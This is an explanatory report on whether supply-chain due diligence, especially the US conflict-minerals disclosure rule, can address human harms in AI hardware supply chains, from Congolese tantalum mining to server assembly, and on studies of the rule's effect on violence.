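# Can supply-chain due diligence govern the human costs of AI compute?

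## AI hardware, its human costs, and what due diligence rules ask of companies

AI compute means the chips, servers and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. Producing it takes mines, smelters, factories that work with hazardous chemicals, and buildings that use as much power and water as a town. People are harmed at all of these places. Supply-chain due diligence is one of the main legal approaches to this harm. Under it, a company works continuously to find, prevent and account for harm in its operations and supply chain, even when the harm happens abroad at a firm it has never dealt with.

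Governments first tried supply-chain due diligence on a large scale with minerals. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo got part of their money from the trade in gold and in the ores of tin, tantalum and tungsten (called 3T minerals, or 3TG with gold). Starting in 2010 with Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act, governments required companies to trace and report where these minerals came from. Tantalum links these rules to AI because it is used in capacitors, small parts that steady the flow of electricity on a circuit board, and AI servers use many of them.

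In *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain*, Johnston (2025) reviewed more than a dozen enacted and pending due diligence laws and concluded that some of them cover AI companies, with notable gaps. Johnston adds that AI companies appear to regard what happens upstream in their supply chains as outside their legal and ethical responsibility.

### One AI server, followed backwards

The main harm from data centres themselves is to the people who live near them. Amnesty International's *What are 'critical minerals' and why do they matter for human rights?* lists air pollution from coal and gas power, noise, water stress and strain on the local grid. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. That share refers to chips, and these companies often rent the buildings that house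 them. Most of the metal is in the buildings rather than in the chips. Each megawatt of capacity contains 60 to 75 tonnes of minerals, mainly in power and cooling equipment, according to Allgood and Hulak's *Metals at scale for AI at scale*; one 80-megawatt Microsoft site in Chicago took about 2,100 tonnes of copper.

Contract manufacturers, mostly Taiwanese, assemble the servers. Their assembly lines share the long hours found across contract electronics, and the migrant workers who start the job in debt to a recruiter. Foxconn alone has roughly 40% of the AI server market, according to Focus Taiwan's *Foxconn expects Q1 AI server rack shipments to grow at rapid pace* (2026). The two other large Taiwanese makers are Wistron and Quanta, according to DIGITIMES's *Foxconn, Wistron, Quanta to sustain trillion-dollar revenue on AI server in 2026*. Seminara and Fernandez (2026), analysts at the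 market research firm IDC, found that contract makers selling directly to customers took 50.2% of all server revenue in the first quarter of 2026, down from 64.1% a year earlier. Branded vendors gained the difference, but they commonly hire the same factories.

The main harm from chip factories is exposure to toxic substances, which affects workers and, through waste and emissions, people living nearby. Chipmaking is also the most concentrated stage of the supply chain. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) puts the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's share of contract chipmaking at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung second at 5.9%. Those figures include chips for phones and many other products, and TSMC's share of AI chips alone is probably higher.

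Component makers supply the rest of the circuit board, and their plants carry much the same risks of chemical exposure and overwork. Three firms make practically all high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts their shares at 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron. For tantalum capacitors, the most serious link to harm is the raw material. Three firms hold 60 to 70% of the market for these capacitors, according to TrendForce's *Tantalum Capacitor Rally on AI*, and the largest, KEMET, belongs to Taiwan's Yageo. Argus' *Ta prices surge on capacitor demand, tight supply* (2026) cites a former Yageo technology chief who said that the boards housing Nvidia's H100 cards carry up to 25 of them. Nvidia's newer GB300 servers also use them.

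Smelters and refiners turn ore into metal or powder of a standard grade. The main harm at this stage is laundering, because once a plant has mixed its batches, nobody can tell a militia's coltan, the ore that yields tantalum, from anyone else's. A relatively small number of companies handle the largest volumes at this stage, according to the OECD's *Due diligence essentials for responsible minerals* (2026). Trade figures show that refined tantalum can come from countries that mine little or none of the ore. China supplied 47% of US imports of tantalum metal and powder in 2021–24, Germany 25% and Kazakhstan 16%, according to the US Geological Survey's data sheet *Tantalum* (Friedline, 2026). China mines about 80 tonnes a year out of a world total of 2,500, and Germany and Kazakhstan do not appear among the mining countries.

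Tantalum ore comes largely from Central Africa, where armed groups tax and extort the people who dig it, and where miners die in the pits. Friedline estimates that Congo mined 1,300 tonnes of tantalum in 2025 and Rwanda 400, together about two thirds of the world's output. Argus reports that traders smuggle much of the ore from Rubaya, a large mine in rebel-held territory, into Rwanda and sell it abroad, so some of the Rwandan tonnage may be Congolese. Landslides in Congo in early 2026 helped push the price of tantalum ore to its highest in more than two decades, according to Reuters' *Tantalite prices jump to over two-decade high on Congo supply fears* (2026).

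So mining is concentrated in a few countries but spread across many producers. Much of it is artisanal, meaning small-scale work done largely by hand and often without a licence. The OECD puts the artisanal share of world tantalum at 25%, which is hard to reconcile with Friedline's numbers, given how much Congolese coltan is mined by hand.

### What a company has to do

The present meaning of due diligence comes from the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, a company should assess its actual and potential effects on people, act on what it finds, track whether the action works, and communicate what it has done. This process covers risks to other people, unlike due diligence before a merger, which looks for risks to the buyer. It is continuous because the risks change. A company with too many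 suppliers to check may start where harm would be most severe, judged by its scale, its scope and whether it could be remedied.

How much a company must do depends on its connection to the harm. If it causes the harm, it must stop. If it contributes, it must stop contributing and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the wrongdoer's practices, to reduce whatever harm remains. Often, though, a supplier commits the abuse, and the company is linked to it only through a business relationship. The company should then use what leverage it has, or build more by joining with other buyers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing how doing so would affect the people concerned.

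A cloud company whose servers contain Rubaya tantalum would normally be in that situation. The Principles do not require it to compensate the miners, though it may help to do so. They also make allowance for "crucial" suppliers, which provide something essential that has no reasonable alternative. TSMC is crucial to most designers of AI chips. A customer may stay with such a supplier, but it must keep showing its own efforts to reduce the harm and accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences of staying.

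The Principles cover every industry and give no instructions about ore. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, wrote the version for minerals and adopted it in 2011. In the third edition of that guidance the OECD (2016) sets out five steps:

1. Build management systems. The company adopts a policy on minerals from conflict areas, writes it into supplier contracts, keeps chain-of-custody records or at least identifies the firms upstream, and opens a channel for complaints.
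2. Identify and assess risks, by comparing the facts of extraction, transport and trade with the policy.
3. Respond to the risks. The company may go on trading while it works on the problem, suspend trade in the meantime, or drop the supplier.
4. Have independent auditors check the due diligence at set points in the chain.
5. Report on all this in public.

Step three requires the most judgement. Under the guidance's model policy, a company must immediately suspend or end its dealings with a supplier if there is a reasonable risk that the supplier is linked to forced labour, other serious abuses or support for non-state armed groups. If government soldiers are carrying out the extortion, the company instead has six months to show measurable improvement before it must suspend or end its dealings. A shorter OECD summary advises companies to disengage only over the most harmful abuses and otherwise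 to work on increasing their leverage. Following the guidance is voluntary, and the five steps became legally binding only where lawmakers wrote them into their own rules.

The OECD's 2026 paper describes suppliers that skip on-the-ground assessments, customers that do not fully use their leverage, and a risk of box-ticking with little effect on the harm. Many buyers have little leverage because supply chains are fragmented and a handful of trading houses dominate the market. Allgood and Hulak similarly argue that data centres use too small a share of the world's metal for their operators to shape outcomes alone.

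That is surely right for copper but may be wrong for tantalum. Argus quotes a market participant who reckoned that if even less than 1% of AI spending went into capacitors, it would exceed anything the market had seen. Buyers on that scale could question three capacitor makers and expect answers.

### Three ways to make companies do it

Lawmakers have three ways to keep companies from ignoring the guidance. The mildest is a disclosure rule, such as Section 1502, which makes companies report what they found but does not forbid the purchase. If such a rule works, it is because investors, customers and campaigners read the reports and the company changes its suppliers to avoid embarrassment. This depends on readers having some way to punish the company, so a phone maker, which sells to the public, has more reason to worry than a capacitor maker, which sells to engineers.

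Other laws require companies to carry out due diligence, and a regulator can penalise a company, or a court hold it liable, for failing to do so. Privacy International cites the French duty-of-care law of 2017 and the German supply chain act of 2021. The European Commission describes a narrower law, in force since January 2021, for companies that import 3TG into the European Union above set volumes. Liability under such laws generally depends on a company's conduct, so a company that took every reasonable step may be within the law even if there is a militia in its supply chain. This is defensible, since no buyer can guarantee what happens at a distant mine, but it also rewards companies for keeping good records. The UN Principles warn companies not to assume that due diligence will by itself clear them of liability for harm they helped to cause.

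An import ban keeps goods linked to an abuse out of a market. The leading example is the US ban on goods made with Uyghur forced labour. Customs officers hold the shipment and the importer quickly loses the sale, without any need for public outrage or a lawsuit. But a supplier can respond by sending goods that aren't linked to the abuse to the country with the ban and selling the rest elsewhere. A ban also can't address harm from a data centre, because the building is never imported.

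### Why smelters became the control point

All three instruments require someone to find out where the ore came from, and a server maker is in a poor position to do it. For 3TG, the industry settled on the smelter as the control point, a stage of the supply chain with so few firms that checking them covers most of the flow. The US Geological Survey reports that when it began mapping the world's processing plants after Congress had acted, company and trade-association representatives identified those plants as the link through which ore can be traced to its mine.

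Due diligence focuses on smelters for two reasons. First, a smelter receives identifiable lots of concentrate but sells what the Responsible Business Alliance's *RMAP Tin and Tantalum Standard* calls a "generic metallic powder, product or compound", so anyone who wants to establish the metal's origin has to do it before smelting. Second, smelters are few compared with the miners above them and the manufacturers below. The Responsible Minerals Initiative's *Why focus on smelters/refiners as the key point in the supply chain?* compares the chain to an hourglass with the smelters at its waist. If 100 manufacturers bought metal from 1,000 mines and each traced its own supply, there could be 100,000 connections to check. With ten smelters in between, there would be at most 11,000, and each manufacturer would have to check ten of them.

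Focusing checks on smelters does save work, but smelters depend on upstream traders and tags to know where their ore came from, so ore with a false label can pass through as easily as ore with a true one. Some refiners are also reluctant to look closely. The OECD observes that many minerals have more refining capacity than ore to fill it, and that refiners on thin margins are under pressure to find new sources.

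Concentration makes a stage of the supply chain easy to inspect, but it can leave customers with little say over the firms they inspect. At a chip factory, customers' lack of power to insist on changes may matter more than the ease of inspection, because the harm happens on the premises and there is no origin to trace.

The same narrowness appeals to governments because it can help them steer who can build and run powerful AI. Using control over AI chips and data centres for this purpose is called compute governance. Its best-known tool is the export control, which bars the sale of advanced chips to certain countries or buyers.

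### Harm that moves instead of shrinking

Displacement occurs when a rule causes a harm to move to another mineral, place, buyer or source of income. A rule can therefore remove the harm from the supply that passes through the control point without reducing the total amount of suffering.

| The harm moves to another... | Example | What would give it away |
|---|---|---|
| mineral | An armed group that can no longer sell coltan takes over gold pits. | Armed men leave coltan sites and turn up at gold sites. |
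| place | Traders carry Congolese coltan into Rwanda and export it as Rwandan. | The neighbour exports more than its mines can produce. |
| buyer | Ore that audited smelters refuse goes to a smelter whose customers do not ask. | Untagged ore sells at a discount while total output holds steady. |
| source of income | A militia that loses its tax on miners loots villages instead. | Attacks on civilians rise away from the mines. |

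The OECD notes that when companies avoid the African Great Lakes because of the conflict, the region's tantalum still remains in international supply chains, and the companies become more dependent on the few countries with large refining capacity.

The number of certified mines and the tonnage of tagged ore can rise whether or not harm falls, so neither figure can show that harm has fallen. Researchers would get better evidence by counting attacks, extortion and forced labour across the whole region, including gold districts and villages without mines, before and after the rule took effect. They would then compare places where the rule applied with similar places where it did not.

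Even that comparison can mislead if a militia leaves a tin district for the neighboring gold district that researchers are using as the comparison area. If violence falls in one and rises in the other by the same amount, the gap between them changes by twice that amount, and the rule appears to have worked well even though total violence is unchanged. Researchers therefore need to check whether harm has moved into their comparison areas, or choose areas too far away for the militia to reach. They should also record miners' household incomes and whether their children survive, since a family that loses its only buyer because of the rule has been harmed too.

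## The US conflict minerals disclosure rule and which AI companies it covers

Congress passed its conflict minerals law as Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which deals mostly with banks and financial markets. The section added a paragraph to the statute under which companies report to their investors, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, became responsible for carrying it out. The SEC understood Congress to expect that publicity would cut armed groups' income from minerals and so press them to stop fighting. The SEC adopted its rule in August 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, studied the rule repeatedly, ending with *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the best source of figures on the filings.

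### From a product to a filing

Under the SEC's final rule, *Conflict Minerals* (2012), a company has duties if it files reports with the SEC and if tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold is "necessary to the functionality or production" of a product it makes or contracts with another firm to make. SEC staff settled many borderline cases in *Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act Frequently Asked Questions* (2013). The metal must be in the product itself, so packaging does not count. A company must ask about generic components bought off the shelf, such as the tantalum capacitors on a circuit board, as well as parts made to its own design. A company that only mines has nothing to report, even if it melts its own gold into rough bars.

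A company covered by the rule then makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry" to find out whether the metals came from Congo or one of the nine countries that bordered it when the SEC wrote the rule, including Rwanda and Uganda, or whether they came from scrap. The SEC did not prescribe a method. According to IAS Plus' *Heads Up — SEC issues final rule on conflict minerals*, a company may rely on statements from a smelter or its own direct suppliers if it has reason to believe them after considering any warning signs. It does not need to hear from every supplier. In practice, almost every company sends its suppliers a questionnaire, usually an industry form called the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template, asking them to name the smelters that processed the metals in their parts.

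If the answers give no reason to suspect that the metal came from Central Africa, the company only has to describe its inquiry briefly on Form SD, a short annual filing due at the end of May. If they do give reason to suspect it, and the metal may not be scrap, the company must carry out due diligence on the metal's source and chain of custody. It must follow a recognised framework, in practice the OECD's five steps, and attach a longer Conflict Minerals Report to the form.

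The original rule also required a narrow independent audit of that report. The auditor checks whether the design of the company's due diligence matches the framework and whether the company did what it describes. The SEC staff excluded from the audit whether the work was complete or reasonable and which suppliers it covered, so a company could leave out half its suppliers and still pass if it described its work accurately.

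Because this is a disclosure rule, the SEC can punish a company for failing to report properly, but not for buying a militia's ore. Even filing late has little consequence. A company that files Form SD late can still use Form S-3, the short registration form that established companies use to raise money quickly, whereas a company that files its annual report late can lose that access.

### What the court and the SEC staff took away

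The rule originally required a company to state, in its report and on its website, which of its products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" (DRC stands for the Democratic Republic of the Congo). An ordinary customer might have noticed that statement. Business groups sued, and a federal appeals court held that forcing a company to say this about its own goods violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The rest of the rule survived, but few shoppers will look up a list of smelters in an SEC database.

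In April 2014 the SEC's staff responded with guidance that no company had to label its products, and that only those choosing to call a product "DRC conflict free" needed an audit. This reversed the incentive to declare a product conflict free, because companies could now avoid paying for an audit by not making the claim. Of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023, seven submitted an audit. GAO examined a random sample of 100 filings and found none that used the label.

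The larger retreat came in April 2017, after the final judgment in the case, when the SEC's staff announced that they would not recommend enforcement against a company that reported its country-of-origin inquiry but left out the due diligence. The rule stayed in place, and the staff told GAO that their statement does not bind the commissioners, who could still bring a case. But the law firm Skadden advised clients in *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) that the relief was still in effect and that the rules were at "a practical standstill". Companies still have to make a good-faith inquiry, describe it on Form SD and post it on their websites.

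### What the companies report

Filings under the rule fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, then rose to 1,017 in 2023. SEC officials attributed the decline to mergers, companies going private and changes of business. People in the industry told GAO that some companies may also have stopped filing because they did not expect the SEC to act against them.

Most companies that still file do more than the SEC would enforce. An estimated 94% of those that filed in 2023 carried out due diligence, six years after SEC staff said they could leave it out. One industry representative attributed this to market pressure and the fear of losing business. That is plausible, since large electronics buyers ask their suppliers for the same information whatever the SEC does. However, the 94% figure makes compliance with the rule look slightly better than it is, because it excludes companies that stopped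 filing.

The table gives GAO's estimates for 2023, which could be off by as much as 10 percentage points either way.

| What the company reported about its metals | After the first inquiry | After due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| They may have come from Congo or a neighbour | 47% | 33% |
| It could not determine whether they did | 33% | 62% |
| They did not come from there | 15% | 0% |
| They were all scrap or recycled | 1% | 0% |

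The second column covers only companies that went on to due diligence, and 5% of those gave no clear answer. Uncertainty rises despite the extra work, probably in part because the question gets harder. A company can have reason to believe that some of its tin is Congolese and still be unable to establish the origin of the metal in its products.

In explaining why they failed, about two thirds of companies mentioned complicated supply chains or suppliers that did not give information product by product, and 43% had received incomplete or inaccurate answers. Even complete and accurate answers would usually let a company trace its metal only as far as the smelter. Smelters treat their sources as commercial secrets, so some audit programmes release only a combined list of source countries for all the plants they check, and a buyer cannot tell which country its own metal came from.

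Congress wanted to know whether the mineral trade was funding armed groups. In GAO's sample, only 15% of the companies that did due diligence said they could tell, and all of them reported that their minerals had not funded such groups. Investors and campaigners therefore had no admission from these companies to act on. Companies have made some progress on the earlier step of determining origin. In 2023, 63% reached at least a preliminary view, 14 points more than in 2015, and the increase came from companies acknowledging that their metals might be from the region.

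### Nvidia has to report

The rule covers companies that contract out the manufacture of their products, so Nvidia is not exempt just because it designs chips and owns no chip factories. Source Intelligence's *Conflict Minerals Education Package* (2014), a summary by a firm that sells compliance services, says a company must have "some actual influence" over how the product is made. Commissioning a processor to one's own design plainly meets this test, unlike putting a logo on someone else's generic product.

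NVIDIA's *Form SD* (2025), the company's report for 2024, lists hardware on which much of the AI industry runs, namely data-centre graphics processors, DGX servers and modules that combine a processor with a graphics chip. Nvidia asked 130 direct suppliers for information and reports that every relevant one responded. Their answers pointed to as many as 246 smelters and refiners. The Responsible Minerals Assurance Process (RMAP), the main smelter audit, had validated 211 of these, including 39 that buy from Congo or its neighbours. Another 27 had closed, suspended work or turned out not to be smelters, three were undergoing an audit, and five had lost their compliant status in early 2025. Thirty-six of the plants process tantalum, including 15 in China and one in Rwanda.

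Nvidia's filing is thorough by the standards of the rule, but it cannot be used to trace the tantalum in a particular server. Its smelter list covers the whole company, from gaming cards to network cables, and people in the industry told GAO that suppliers often name the smelters behind everything they sell, not just what the customer bought. Nvidia therefore writes "up to" 246 smelters. It has no direct dealings with smelters and "no independent means of determining the source" of their ore, and it concludes that it could not establish the origin of all the metals in its products. The filing describes using only conflict-free metal as a goal. Nvidia does not label its products conflict-free, so under the 2014 guidance its report does not need an audit.

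Nvidia also seems to have some leverage over its supply chain. It reports that it asked certain suppliers to remove high-risk smelters, and that it dropped some companies partly because they had not followed its minerals policy. Since 2013, it has asked more than 100 smelters to accept an audit. Outsiders cannot check how much this changed, because the filing does not name the suppliers or smelters that Nvidia removed. But this is the sort of pressure Congress hoped for, from a customer that suppliers can't easily ignore.

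### Cloud companies and AI developers mostly do not

Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own AI chips, have contractors make them and install them in their own data centres. They have as much influence over manufacturing as Nvidia does, but they do not have the same duty to report, because of an SEC staff answer about cruise ships. The staff said they would not object if a cruise line did not report on the metals in a ship built to its order, because they do not regard equipment used to provide a service as a "product" if the service provider keeps it, the customer must return it, or the customer will abandon it afterwards.

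A cloud company's chips fit this description closely, because customers rent computing time and never own the hardware. The answer appears to cover even a rack that a cloud company installs on a customer's premises, if the contract requires the customer to return it. If the company sold the same rack outright, it would have to ask where the tin and tantalum came from. These companies must report on their phones, smart speakers and games consoles, but the staff have in effect told them that they need not discuss their servers, though they may choose to.

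Other companies' filings fill only part of the gap. Nvidia reports on the processors it sells to cloud companies, and TSMC, which also files with the SEC, has to report on the chips that cloud companies commission from it. But the tantalum is mainly in capacitors on the circuit boards. Many of the firms that assemble those boards into servers are listed in Taiwan and not in the United States, and a company that files nothing with the SEC has no duty under Section 1502. So tantalum from eastern Congo could reach a US data centre in a custom-built server without any company along the way having to report it.

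AI developers are even further from being covered by the rule. A developer that rents servers makes nothing containing metal, and one that buys standard servers has not contracted to manufacture them, even if its name is etched on the case. A developer that commissions its own chips to run its models is exempt under the cruise-ship answer, as a cloud company is, because it sells access to software. If a developer that files with the SEC began selling a headset or a speaker, it would have to report on that device.

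Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The listing made it subject to SEC reporting, but newly listed companies get a grace period. SEC staff do not object if they start with the first calendar year that begins at least eight months after their registration takes effect. For a registration completed in November 2026, the eight months end in July 2027, so the first reporting year would be 2028 and the first Form SD would be due at the end of May 2029. Even then, Anthropic would have to file only if it had started selling hardware. Otherwise, it can comply fully with Section 1502 without asking where any of the metal in its servers came from.

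All of this depends on staff guidance, which the SEC's commissioners have neither approved nor disapproved. The staff could easily narrow the gap for cloud companies by withdrawing the cruise-ship answer, without a vote in Congress, but the pressure in Washington is to end the rule.

### The attempt to end the rule

House Financial Services Committee chairman French Hill and vice chairman Bill Huizenga (2026) wrote to President Trump on 2 June. No other member signed. They asked him to determine whether the recent US-brokered accords between Congo and Rwanda justify ending Section 1502's disclosure requirements, and at least to revise or waive them.

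Hill and Huizenga mainly argue that the United States depends too heavily on China to process the four metals, which go into semiconductors and weapons, and that the rules have helped Chinese firms gain influence in Central Africa. They say American and allied firms considered the rules unworkable and left the region rather than risk their reputations. Their letter includes a Rwandan mining minister's 2015 complaint to Congress that the result was an "Africa-free" rather than a conflict-free market. NAM, the lobby group for US manufacturers, has made a similar case to the State Department, reporting that many companies and smelters decided to take no minerals from the Congo region.

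Some buyers surely avoided the region, but the letter gives little evidence that this helped China. One of its two references for Chinese control of Congolese mining is about copper and cobalt mines in Lualaba, a southern province. Section 1502 covers neither metal, so it can hardly explain who owns those mines. The filings are also hard to reconcile with an Africa-free market. Nearly half the companies that made an inquiry in 2023 reported that their metals might come from Congo or its neighbours, and Nvidia's supply chain includes 39 smelters that buy there. But these figures only cover metal purchases, and an American firm might buy Congolese tantalum from a smelter and still be unwilling to invest in a mine.

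The letter's figures for compliance, $709 million and six million staff hours, are old and come from a 2015 newspaper article. That is a lot of money for unreliable reports, but far less than the $9.4 billion to $16 billion in initial costs that NAM forecast in 2011. Since 2017, companies have also been able to file a short description of their inquiry without much fear of the SEC. If companies still avoid Central Africa, the more likely reasons are customers, reputation and the war, and a waiver would not remove any of those. Hill and Huizenga's stronger evidence is GAO's finding that the rule has not reduced violence in Congo.

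The statute gives the President two ways to change or end the disclosure requirements. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank that has campaigned against the rule, the SEC "shall revise or temporarily waive" the requirements if the President tells it that this is in the national security interest, and such a waiver can last up to two years. The word "shall" means the SEC must comply. Permanent termination is harder, because the President must certify to Congress that armed groups are no longer directly involved in the minerals trade and benefiting from it. That would be difficult to certify honestly while rebels control the Rubaya coltan mine, so a waiver is more likely.

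The first Trump administration considered suspending the rule in 2017. The Intercept's *draft presidential memorandum suspending conflict minerals rule* reproduces a leaked text that would have ordered the SEC to waive the requirements temporarily, but no waiver followed. The 2026 letter has no legal force of its own. Unless the President sends the SEC a determination or certifies to Congress that armed groups no longer benefit from the trade, companies' duties stay the same, and their reports for 2026 are due at the end of May 2027.

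## Did the US rule reduce violence in eastern Congo?

The US rule probably did not reduce violence in eastern Congo. Most of the statistical evidence suggests that violence became more common in the areas the law targeted, mainly around gold mines. The evidence for tin, tantalum and tungsten mines is mixed, with some signs of improvement.

Four of the five main studies suggest that the US rule did not reduce violence. Parker and Vadheim's *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017) found that armed groups looted civilians more often after the law passed and that their battles shifted towards gold areas. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt's *More legislation, more violence?* (2018) had three more years of data and a much fuller map of mines, and also found more violence in gold areas. Bloem's *Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (2023) looked at Congo as a whole and found a larger increase than earlier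 researchers had. The most recent study, Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues' *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (2026), has data to the end of 2022 and again links the violence to gold. The main dissent is Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues' *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (2024), which found that companies used more certified smelters and that conflict around mines fell relative to other places.

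### Comparing places before and after the law

Nobody can observe what eastern Congo would have been like without the law, so all five studies use difference-in-differences or an extension of it. This method compares the change in violence in places the law should have affected more with the change in places it should have affected less. Suppose armed men attacked in 10% of months in the first group before the law and in 16% after it, while the figure in the second group rose from 6% to 8%. The estimated effect of the law is the six-point rise in the first group minus the two-point rise in the second, or an increase of four percentage points.

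This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. No test can prove it, but researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends before the law. Stoop et al. and Rockmore et al. both found broadly similar trends until July 2010 and a widening gap afterwards.

Researchers compare territories, roughly equivalent to US counties, within eastern Congo. The targeted group is the territories where President Joseph Kabila banned artisanal mining between September 2010 and March 2011, plus a few others with mines on a US State Department map of conflict areas. Data on violence come from ACLED, a database of conflict events that relies on news, aid agencies and local observers. Mine locations come from IPIS, a Belgian research institute that sends teams to map artisanal sites.

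| Study | Data | Comparison | Effect dated from | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2004–2012; 659 artisanal mines | Targeted and other territories in eastern Congo | July 2010 | Looting at least 143% likelier; battles shifted to gold areas |
| Stoop and colleagues | 2004–2015; 2,282 artisanal mines | 27 targeted and 43 other territories in eastern Congo | July 2010 | With an average number of gold mines, battles up 44%, looting 51% and violence against civilians 28% |
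| Bloem | 2004–2016 | Congo and African countries outside the law | July 2010 | Conflict roughly doubled in Congo; no effect across all covered countries together |
| Baik and colleagues | 2010–2019; industrial mines across Africa | Mining and other areas, in countries inside and outside the law | 2015 | 34.6% fewer conflicts in covered mining regions, relative to elsewhere |
| Rockmore and colleagues | July 2004–December 2022; about 2,800 artisanal mines | Targeted and other territories and cities in eastern Congo | July 2010 | Violent events 69% likelier with average gold mining; no clear effect at 3T mines |

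### The early evidence of harm

Parker and Vadheim's mine map was based on visits made between 2008 and 2010, and it lacked most of the mines because poor roads and insecurity had kept the teams from many sites. Stoop and colleagues suspected that the law had most affected the accessible mines, so they repeated the analysis with the updated map. For the same years, the estimated rise in looting in an average targeted territory dropped from 127% to 89%. The rise is still large, but the lower estimate suggests that the incomplete map had led to an overestimate of the harm.

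Once the data included 2013 to 2015, looting and violence against civilians were no longer clearly higher in the average targeted territory. Battles were up 46%, but the evidence for this was weak by the usual statistical standards. The effect of gold mines lasted. For every ten gold mines in a targeted territory, the chance of a battle in a given month rose by 1.2 percentage points. These territories had 46.8 gold mines on average, which implies an increase of about 5.6 points, or 44% above the monthly chance of 12.7% before the law.

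The 44% is therefore the part of the increase associated with gold mining. It compares the average targeted territory with a targeted territory that has no gold mines. In the quarter of territories with the most gold mines (68 to 193 each), the same calculation gives a 135% increase in battles.

The results for 3T mines were slightly better. Looting fell a little as the number of 3T mines in a territory rose, though this evidence was also weak. Stoop and colleagues warn that both miners and armed men had left for the gold areas, so people who stayed may have been no safer.

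Studies inside eastern Congo may understate the harm, because armed groups can move into the comparison territories. Bloem avoided this problem by comparing Congo with countries in sub-Saharan Africa that the law does not cover. *The Unintended Consequences of Regulating 'Conflict Minerals' in Africa's Great Lakes Region*, Bloem's summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that a typical district in Congo had a conflict event in one month out of seven before the law, and that the rate doubled afterwards.

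Ordinary significance tests are unreliable when only one country is affected. Bloem instead calculated the law's "effect" in each of the other countries, as if it had applied there rather than in Congo. Congo's increase was larger than nearly all of these estimates.

But a comparison between countries also includes the effects of everything else that happened in Congo after 2010. In 2012, for example, the M23 rebels captured the capital of North Kivu, one of the main mining provinces, for reasons unrelated to the US rule. Bloem's estimate is therefore probably too high, and the estimates from inside Congo may be too low because of movement between territories.

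### More certified smelters, and perhaps less conflict

Baik and colleagues provide the best evidence that the rule did what its supporters wanted, at least among smelters. They collected the smelter lists that companies attached to their filings. On average, 44.6% of the smelters on a company's list had passed an industry audit in 2014, compared with 81.9% in 2018. When a smelter gained certification, about 23 more companies named it as a source. Companies also listed more certified smelters if more people had downloaded their earlier filings, which fits the theory that companies change suppliers to avoid embarrassment.

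These figures cover only the minority of filers that published a usable list of smelters, 147 companies in 2014 and 316 in 2018. Those companies are probably more careful than the rest. Still, the change is large, and so many smelters probably would not have paid for audits if their customers had not asked.

Baik and colleagues ran two tests of whether this reduced violence. First, they divided Africa into about 10,000 squares, each roughly 55 kilometres across. They compared the change in conflict in covered countries' mining areas with the change in other areas of the same countries, then subtracted the equivalent difference for countries outside the law. By this measure, the covered mining areas had 34.6% fewer conflicts after 2014.

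This is a relative fall. According to a footnote, the number of conflicts in these areas may have stayed about level while it rose around mines elsewhere in Africa. The map also includes only large industrial mines and does not clearly separate 3TG mines from the rest. An industrial copper mine in Zambia would count as a mining area because Zambia borders Congo. Armed groups mostly extort artisanal miners, so a test based on industrial mines provides little evidence about whether those groups lost income or stopped fighting.

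The second test is more relevant because it uses artisanal mines in eastern Congo, and here the results look much more like those of the other studies. Baik and colleagues report that conflict became 22.8% less likely in targeted territories with an average number of 3T mines, and 17.3% more likely in those with an average number of gold mines. However, both figures leave out a general increase that the authors estimated for all targeted territories. Adding it back changes the result:

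- Being in the targeted area raised the monthly chance of conflict by 10.7 percentage points.
- Each 3T mine lowered it by 0.3 points. Territories that had any 3T mines had 27.3 on average, so the total reduction was 8.2 points.
- The net change in such a territory, if it had no gold mines, was therefore an increase of about 2.5 points.

A territory would have needed about 36 3T mines and no gold mines for conflict to fall below the level predicted from the comparison group. These coefficients are rounded, and an increase of 2.5 points may not be distinguishable from no change. But the result does not support the claim that conflict fell in a typical tin or coltan territory. It suggests that 3T mines offset most of a general increase in conflict in the targeted area. The increase was larger in territories that also had many gold mines.

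### Where the 69% comes from

Rockmore and colleagues report that violent events became 69% more likely in targeted areas with an average number of gold mines. They divide eastern Congo into 90 territories and cities and record, for each month, whether each one had any violent events. This yes-or-no measure makes the result less sensitive to better reporting, because an extra report doesn't change the record for a month that already has a reported event.

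Readers can check the 69% using the paper's published averages, starting with the average number of gold mines in a targeted area. The variable for gold mines under the law averages 13.04 across all areas and months, including zeros for all comparison areas and all months before the law. Only 27% of the observations come from targeted areas after the law, so the average there is 13.04 ÷ 0.27, or about 48 mines.

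Next, each gold mine raises the chance of violence in a given month by 0.001, so 48 of them raise it by 0.048. The average chance across all areas and months is 0.18. Dividing 0.048 by 0.18 gives an increase of only 27%. To get near the published figure, one also has to add the general effect of being in a targeted area, which is 0.061:

(0.061 + 0.048) ÷ 0.18 ≈ 61%

Rounding can account for the rest. A published coefficient of 0.001 could be anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015, and a value of 0.0013 would give a 69% increase in the chance of at least one violent event in a month, from 18% to about 30%.

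About half of this increase comes from the general effect, which Rockmore and colleagues describe as not statistically significant. Gold mines alone would account for an increase of about 40% at most. The paper also reports that battles became 102% more likely, but the same calculation gives 73%, and rounding does not quite explain the difference.

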